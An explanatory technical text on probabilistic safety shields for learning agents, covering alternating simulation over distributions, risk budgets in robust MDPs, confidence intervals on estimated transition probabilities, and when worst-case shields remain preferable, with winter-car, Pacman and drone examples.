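The worst-case game rules out every input that could lead to an accident, however unlikely. On icy roads this keeps the winter car at low speed forever, and some systems have no winning region at all. If wind strength follows a normal distribution, for example, a gust strong enough to push a hovering drone into a building is always possible. The engineer can instead require only that the probability of a run ever reaching an unsafe state not exceed a limit p.

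This requirement needs a model with probabilities, such as a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives a probability distribution over the next states for each state x and input u instead of a set F(x,u). Suppose that in the model, braking at high speed makes the winter car skid with probability 2%, and that a skidding car always ends up off the road. A car that speeds up once and then brakes has an accident with probability at most 2%, so a limit of p = 5% allows some fast driving.

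Matching successor sets does not show that a shield keeps the probability of harm within such a limit. Suppose the real car skids with probability 10% in a single fast stop, which is twice the permitted risk. The model still passes the test for alternating simulation, because the model and the car have the same successor set, {slow, skidding}.

### Matching distributions

To compare probabilities, the engineer extends R from pairs of states to pairs of distributions. Let Δ be a distribution over concrete states and Θ a distribution over abstract states. A coupling of Δ and Θ is a joint distribution over pairs (x1, x2) whose marginals are Δ for x1 and Θ for x2. The extended relation, called the lifting of R, relates Δ to Θ if some coupling puts all its probability on pairs in R.

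Suppose a car's speed after braking is 10, 20 or 30 kilometres an hour, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The model has two overlapping cells, "low" for speeds up to 20 and "high" for speeds from 20, and gives each a probability of 0.5. This coupling shows that the distributions match:

| Real speed | low | high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
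| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two zeros are for the pairs outside R. If the model gave "high" a probability of 0.2, no coupling would exist, because the outcome of 30 kilometres an hour has probability 0.3, all of which must be matched with "high".

When the cells partition the state space, the probability of each cell must equal the total probability of the concrete states in it. The model with the 2% skid probability does not meet this condition, since the real car skids with probability 10%.

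### Adding the environment's choices

If the engineer knows every probability exactly, it is enough that each abstract input has a real counterpart with a matching distribution. This condition is called probabilistic simulation. But some influences, such as worn tyres, have no known probabilities, only a range of possible values. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* treats these influences as moves of a second player, who picks a disturbance v. The input and the disturbance together determine the distribution, and chance then picks the next state. R is a probabilistic alternating simulation if, for every pair (x1, x2) in R,

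For every abstract input u2, there is a real input u1 such that, for every real disturbance v1, there is an abstract disturbance v2 for which the lifting of R relates the two distributions over next states.

The quantifiers come in the same order as in ordinary alternating simulation, but the environment picks distributions instead of states. Related states must also have the same labels, the initial distributions must match, and each concrete state must be related to exactly one abstract state.

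Under this relation, an abstract policy's guarantees also hold for the real policy refined from it. The refined policy looks up the abstract state for the current real state, takes the input that the abstract policy chooses there, and applies a matching real input. Its probability of meeting a requirement under the worst real disturbances is at least as high as the abstract policy's probability under the worst abstract disturbances.

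The paper states this result for every requirement on sequences of labels, but it lets disturbances depend only on the current state. Such disturbances are enough when the requirement is to avoid unsafe states. The result can fail when a requirement compares a later label with an earlier one, because the concrete state may record the earlier label when the abstract state does not. The engineer then has to add the relevant history to the abstract state.

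The case study is a vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe areas. Its state consists of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. Normally distributed noise disturbs the heading, and the model specifies the vehicle's steering sensitivity and drag coefficient only as ranges. The abstraction has 320,000 cells and 49 inputs, and each transition has an interval of probabilities instead of a single probability.

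| Range of both parameters | Transitions | Computation time | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.85 | 205 million | 14 min | 0.996 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 354 million | 24 min | 0.995 |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | not reported | not reported | no useful guarantee |

The policies for the first two rows succeeded in all 10,000 simulated runs. But those runs kept both parameters at 0.85, while the guarantee covers parameters that change at every step in the most harmful way.

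### Why one list of inputs per state is not enough

The refinement theorem covers one policy at a time, but a shield has to work for whatever policy the agent learns. In the worst-case game, a fixed list of allowed inputs for each state is enough. When the limit on the probability of harm is above zero, small risks add up over repeated steps. If accelerating makes the slow car fast half the time, each attempt adds one percentage point of risk. A shield that allows one percentage point of added risk at each step would permit every attempt, and the car would eventually leave the road.

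Researchers call shields with such a tolerance δ-shields. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* shows that δ-shields do not enforce a limit on the total risk. It also proves that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without restricting some safe policy.

The proof uses a small example in which the probability of an accident must not exceed 50%. Chance first leads to state A or state B with equal probability. In each state, one input is harmless and another causes an accident, so an agent stays within the limit unless it chooses the dangerous input in both. When an agent chooses the dangerous input in A, the shield has no information about what that agent would have done in B. If the shield allows the dangerous input in both states, an agent that chooses it in both will always have an accident. If the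 shield blocks the input in either state, it interferes with an agent that chooses it only in that state and is therefore within the limit.

### A budget for risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the shield the missing information by having the agent divide the permitted risk. In the example, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to A and 0 to B, or the reverse, before chance decides between them. The impossibility proof does not cover this design because the proof concerns shields whose only inputs are the history and the proposed choice.

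The model is a robust MDP, in which P(x,u) is a set of distributions. At each step an adversary picks one of them, and its choice can depend on the whole history. In the winter car example, we assume the probability of a skid when braking at high speed is between 0.5% and 2%.

Before the system runs, the engineer computes a number V(x) for each state. V is 1 wherever the run has already violated the requirement, and everywhere else it satisfies

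> V(x) ≥ min over inputs u of the max over μ in P(x,u) of the average of V(x′) under μ.

V(x) is then an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the controller plays as safely as it can and the adversary as harmfully as it can. V is 0 when the car is stopped or slow, 0.02 when it is fast and 1 when it is skidding. A program that starts from zero and updates repeatedly approaches the correct values from below, so if it stops early, the engineer still has to check the inequality.

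The worst-case game is the special case in which P(x,u) contains every distribution over F(x,u). The smallest possible V then takes only the values 0 and 1, and the states with value 0 form the winning region.

While the system runs, the shield stores a budget b, which starts at p. Each step then works as follows:

1. The agent's side proposes a probability for each input and a budget for each possible next state. No budget may be lower than V in that state.
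2. For each input, the shield computes the highest average budget that any distribution in P(x,u) could produce. It accepts the proposal if these figures, weighted by the inputs' probabilities, average at most b.
3. The system moves, and the budget assigned to the new state becomes b.

A slow car with b = 0.05 accelerates and assigns 0.05 to both outcomes, slow and fast. If it becomes fast and brakes, skidding needs a budget of 1 and may have a probability of 2%. The budget b′ for slow must therefore satisfy 0.02 + 0.98·b′ ≤ 0.05, so b′ is at most 0.031. If the car becomes fast and brakes without skidding a second time, 0.011 remains. Accelerating again needs at least half of 0.02, or 0.01, so the budget is just enough if the car assigns 0.02 to fast and 0.0017 to slow. If it then stays slow, the shield blocks a plan that accelerates with certainty but would accept one that accelerates with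 a probability of about 17%.

This shield is provably realizable and sound if V is at most p in the initial state. It is realizable because the budget never falls below V, so the shield always allows the safest input. It is sound because, whatever the adversary does, the expected budget never rises above p, and every run that has violated the requirement has a budget of 1. The probability of a violation is therefore at most p after any number of steps, for any policy that follows the shield.

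A separate theorem limits how much reward the shield can cost. It requires V in the initial state to be strictly below p, and each sequence of abstract states and inputs to determine the concrete states. Let e be the largest amount by which V exceeds its smallest possible value, and let B bound the size of the total reward. The best policy under the shield then earns at most 2Bε less than the best safe policy, where

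> ε = e / (e + p − V(initial state)).

If V is accurate to within 0.001 and the initial state leaves a margin of 0.049, then ε is 0.02 and the loss is at most 4% of B. If V is exact, the loss is zero.

Their software assigns the budgets by a simple rule, so the agent only has to choose inputs. The rule raises V by the same amount in every next state, as far as b allows. This keeps the shield sound but may exclude the division of the budget that would earn the most reward.

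### What the abstraction must preserve

The concrete system may have infinitely many states, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute the shield on a finite quotient. An abstraction map α assigns each concrete state to an abstract one. Two concrete states may share an abstract state only if they have the same labels, the same enabled inputs and, for each input, the same set of distributions over abstract states. The quotient uses this common set as its own P.

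These conditions replace the two obligations on moves. Equal inputs ensure that the real system can carry out whatever the shield allows. Equal sets ensure that, whichever distribution the adversarial environment picks in the real system, adding up its probabilities within each abstract state gives a distribution in the quotient's set. The shield already accounts for the worst distribution in that set, so the real outcome cannot be worse.

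Safety needs only half of this equality, namely that the abstract set contains every distribution that can occur. If it also contains extra distributions, the highest average budget can only rise and the shield becomes stricter, just as extra successors make a worst-case shield stricter. Excluding distributions that never occur matters for reward.

This distinction is useful for grids, which rarely satisfy the equality. A car is more likely to skid at 100 kilometres an hour than at 60, although both speeds may belong to the same cell, "fast". The engineer can give that cell an interval that covers both skid probabilities, which preserves the safety argument but not the theorem about reward.

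The quotient can be much smaller than the original. In a version of Pacman, coins lie on 28 cells, so there are up to 2²⁸ combinations of remaining coins for each position of Pacman and the ghost. Coins don't affect how either moves, and the quotient that omits them has 4,624 states. Pacman's path determines which coins remain, so the theorem about reward also applies. It does not apply to a media-streaming task in which the quotient omits a randomly changing data buffer, because many buffer histories correspond to the same abstract history.

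### Stating a confidence

An engineer who doesn't know the probabilities can estimate them from samples, but the best estimate may be too low. Suppose the car skids in 5 of 1,000 trial stops, although the true probability is 1%. With a limit of 5%, a shield that relies on the estimate of 0.5% would allow about ten fast stops, but the real risk of those ten stops is 9.6%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for a probability estimated from repeated trials. For 5 skids in 1,000 stops, the 95% interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. A shield using the upper limit would allow only four fast stops, with a real risk of 3.9%.

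Together, the transition intervals define a robust MDP. For the whole model to be right with 95% confidence, the program divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible transitions. A grid world with 225 cells and five inputs has up to 253,125 possible transitions, so each interval may miss the true probability with a chance of about two in ten million. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the learned sets contain the true quotient's distributions, and the shield is sound on the real system.

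If the engineer knows which transitions are possible, a possible transition that never occurs in the samples gets an interval that starts at zero. For example, after 1,000 stops without a skid, the upper limit of a single 95% interval for the probability of a skid is 0.37%. If the engineer doesn't know which transitions are possible, no number of samples can rule out an unseen one without a further assumption.

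The researchers then assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. Once the lower limits on the probabilities of the observed transitions add up to more than one minus this minimum, no other transition can exist. In the grid world, with a minimum of 2.5%, a state and input that always lead to the same cell need about 640 samples by this formula. States and inputs with several possible outcomes need more.

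The confidence level and the limit p describe different risks. If the model is right, the probability of an accident in each run is at most p. A 95% confidence level leaves a 5% chance that the samples were misleading, in which case every run may exceed that limit. If p is also 5%, the overall probability of an accident in one run can be as high as 9.75%.

The samples must also be collected safely. In the experiments, a simulator generated them for every state and input before the shield was built, so the stated confidence does not cover errors in the simulator.

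### Best estimates compared with intervals

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on six tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and input:

| Task | Requirement | Abstract states | Permitted probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast mode at most 50 times | 1,040 | 50% |
| Media streaming, variant | Keep a danger level at or below 20 | 2,222 | 50% |
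| Grid world | Never enter a bomb cell | 225 | 50% |
| Grid world, variant | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay another step | 4,950, including the automaton | 1% |
| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 4,624 | 5% |
| Pacman, slippery | Never meet the ghost | 4,624 | 50% |

They compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one used best estimates, and two used intervals. Of the two interval shields, one was given the possible transitions in advance and the other was given only the minimum probability.

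With small and moderate samples, agents using the shields based on best estimates earned high rewards, but these shields often missed the required safety level, for example in Pacman. Both kinds of interval shield met the requirement wherever the program could build them. In slippery Pacman, small samples gave such wide intervals that no shield could meet the limit from the initial state. As the samples grew, the rewards under the interval shields approached those under the shield with full knowledge.

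Each evaluation used 15 episodes, which is too few to check a limit of 5%. Even 15 episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of up to 18%. The experiments show that best estimates can fail, but the evidence for the interval shields comes mainly from the proof.

### Other guarantees and what they assume

An engineer who knows the whole MDP can do without declared budgets. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* starts with a shield that allows only the safest inputs, then adds choices from an agent's records. It keeps each addition only if even the worst agent under the new shield would stay within the limit on the probability of harm. The order of additions matters because, after one risky choice is accepted, adding a more useful one can exceed the limit.

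In a drone delivery task with a 20% limit on the probability of an accident, an agent that ignored safety had an accident with probability 24%. The safest-inputs shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. A δ-shield allowed all of the choices and left the risk at 24%. The shield built from records allowed 66% of them and reached exactly 20% risk. Such a shield can grow while the agent operates, but only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, an agent could exceed the limit even though each version of the shield was safe.

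*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without knowing the transition probabilities. It looks for a set of safe states from which some policy can keep the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The method assumes that the transition probabilities are an unknown linear combination of features the engineer has chosen correctly, and that a small safe set is available at the start.

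The method uses recorded transitions to estimate the probability of staying in the set, then subtracts an allowance for statistical error. It certifies the set on independent data, because a set that fits one batch by luck would also pass a test on that batch. The result holds with a stated confidence, but only for N steps. If N is greater than 1, the theorem does not cover an agent that freely combines the allowed inputs from step to step.

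Two kinds of agent were trained 30 times each on a task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. With the shield, the number of runs without any unsafe step rose from 9 to 30 for both kinds. The number that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one kind and fell from 23 to 20 for the other. The software used a tuned error allowance instead of the one in the theory, so these runs do not test the stated confidence.

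Saharsh and colleagues prove a bound on the expected error, assuming known dynamics, bounded noise and a form of incremental stability. If the expected error is 0.1 metres, the error exceeds 0.5 metres with probability at most 20% at any one step. These probabilities can add up over many steps, so the bound alone does not limit the risk over a whole run.

### When to keep the worst-case game

A worst-case shield requires only the set of possible successor states, not their probabilities. It therefore remains valid if a road becomes icier after the engineer collects the data, provided the model already includes skidding. It also covers disturbances from an opponent, or from several faults with a common cause, which may not follow any fixed distribution. A robust MDP covers these cases only when the distributions stay within the sets it specifies.

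The worst-case game is also preferable when accidents must not accumulate over repeated use. A limit of 1% per trip permits a 63% chance of at least one accident over 100 independent trips. For a large fleet, the engineer would have to choose a very small p, and estimating such small probabilities takes many samples.

Accepting some risk may bring little benefit. In a larger drone task in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, the safest-inputs shield allowed 98.7% of a cautious agent's choices, and the probabilistic shield built from records allowed 99.0%. An engineer can check this in advance by solving the worst-case game and measuring how often the resulting shield would block the agent.

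Replacing the adversary with chance does not make it easier to avoid unsafe states with certainty. In a finite model, any violation happens after finitely many steps, so a path to it that the adversary could force also has a positive probability when the moves are random. Randomness does help with progress. A car waiting for a gap in traffic may wait forever in the worst case, but if gaps appear at random, one will eventually come.

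In *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games*, an extended version of a 2021 conference paper, Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues use this difference to split the problem into two steps. They first find the winning region, the states from which the controller can meet the requirement with probability 1, using only which successors are possible. They then use numerical probabilities to compute the highest probability of reaching that region. For the winter car, the winning region is {stopped, slow}, and a fast car can return to it by braking with probability at least 98%. The engineer therefore needs accurate skid probabilities only for driving outside the winning region.
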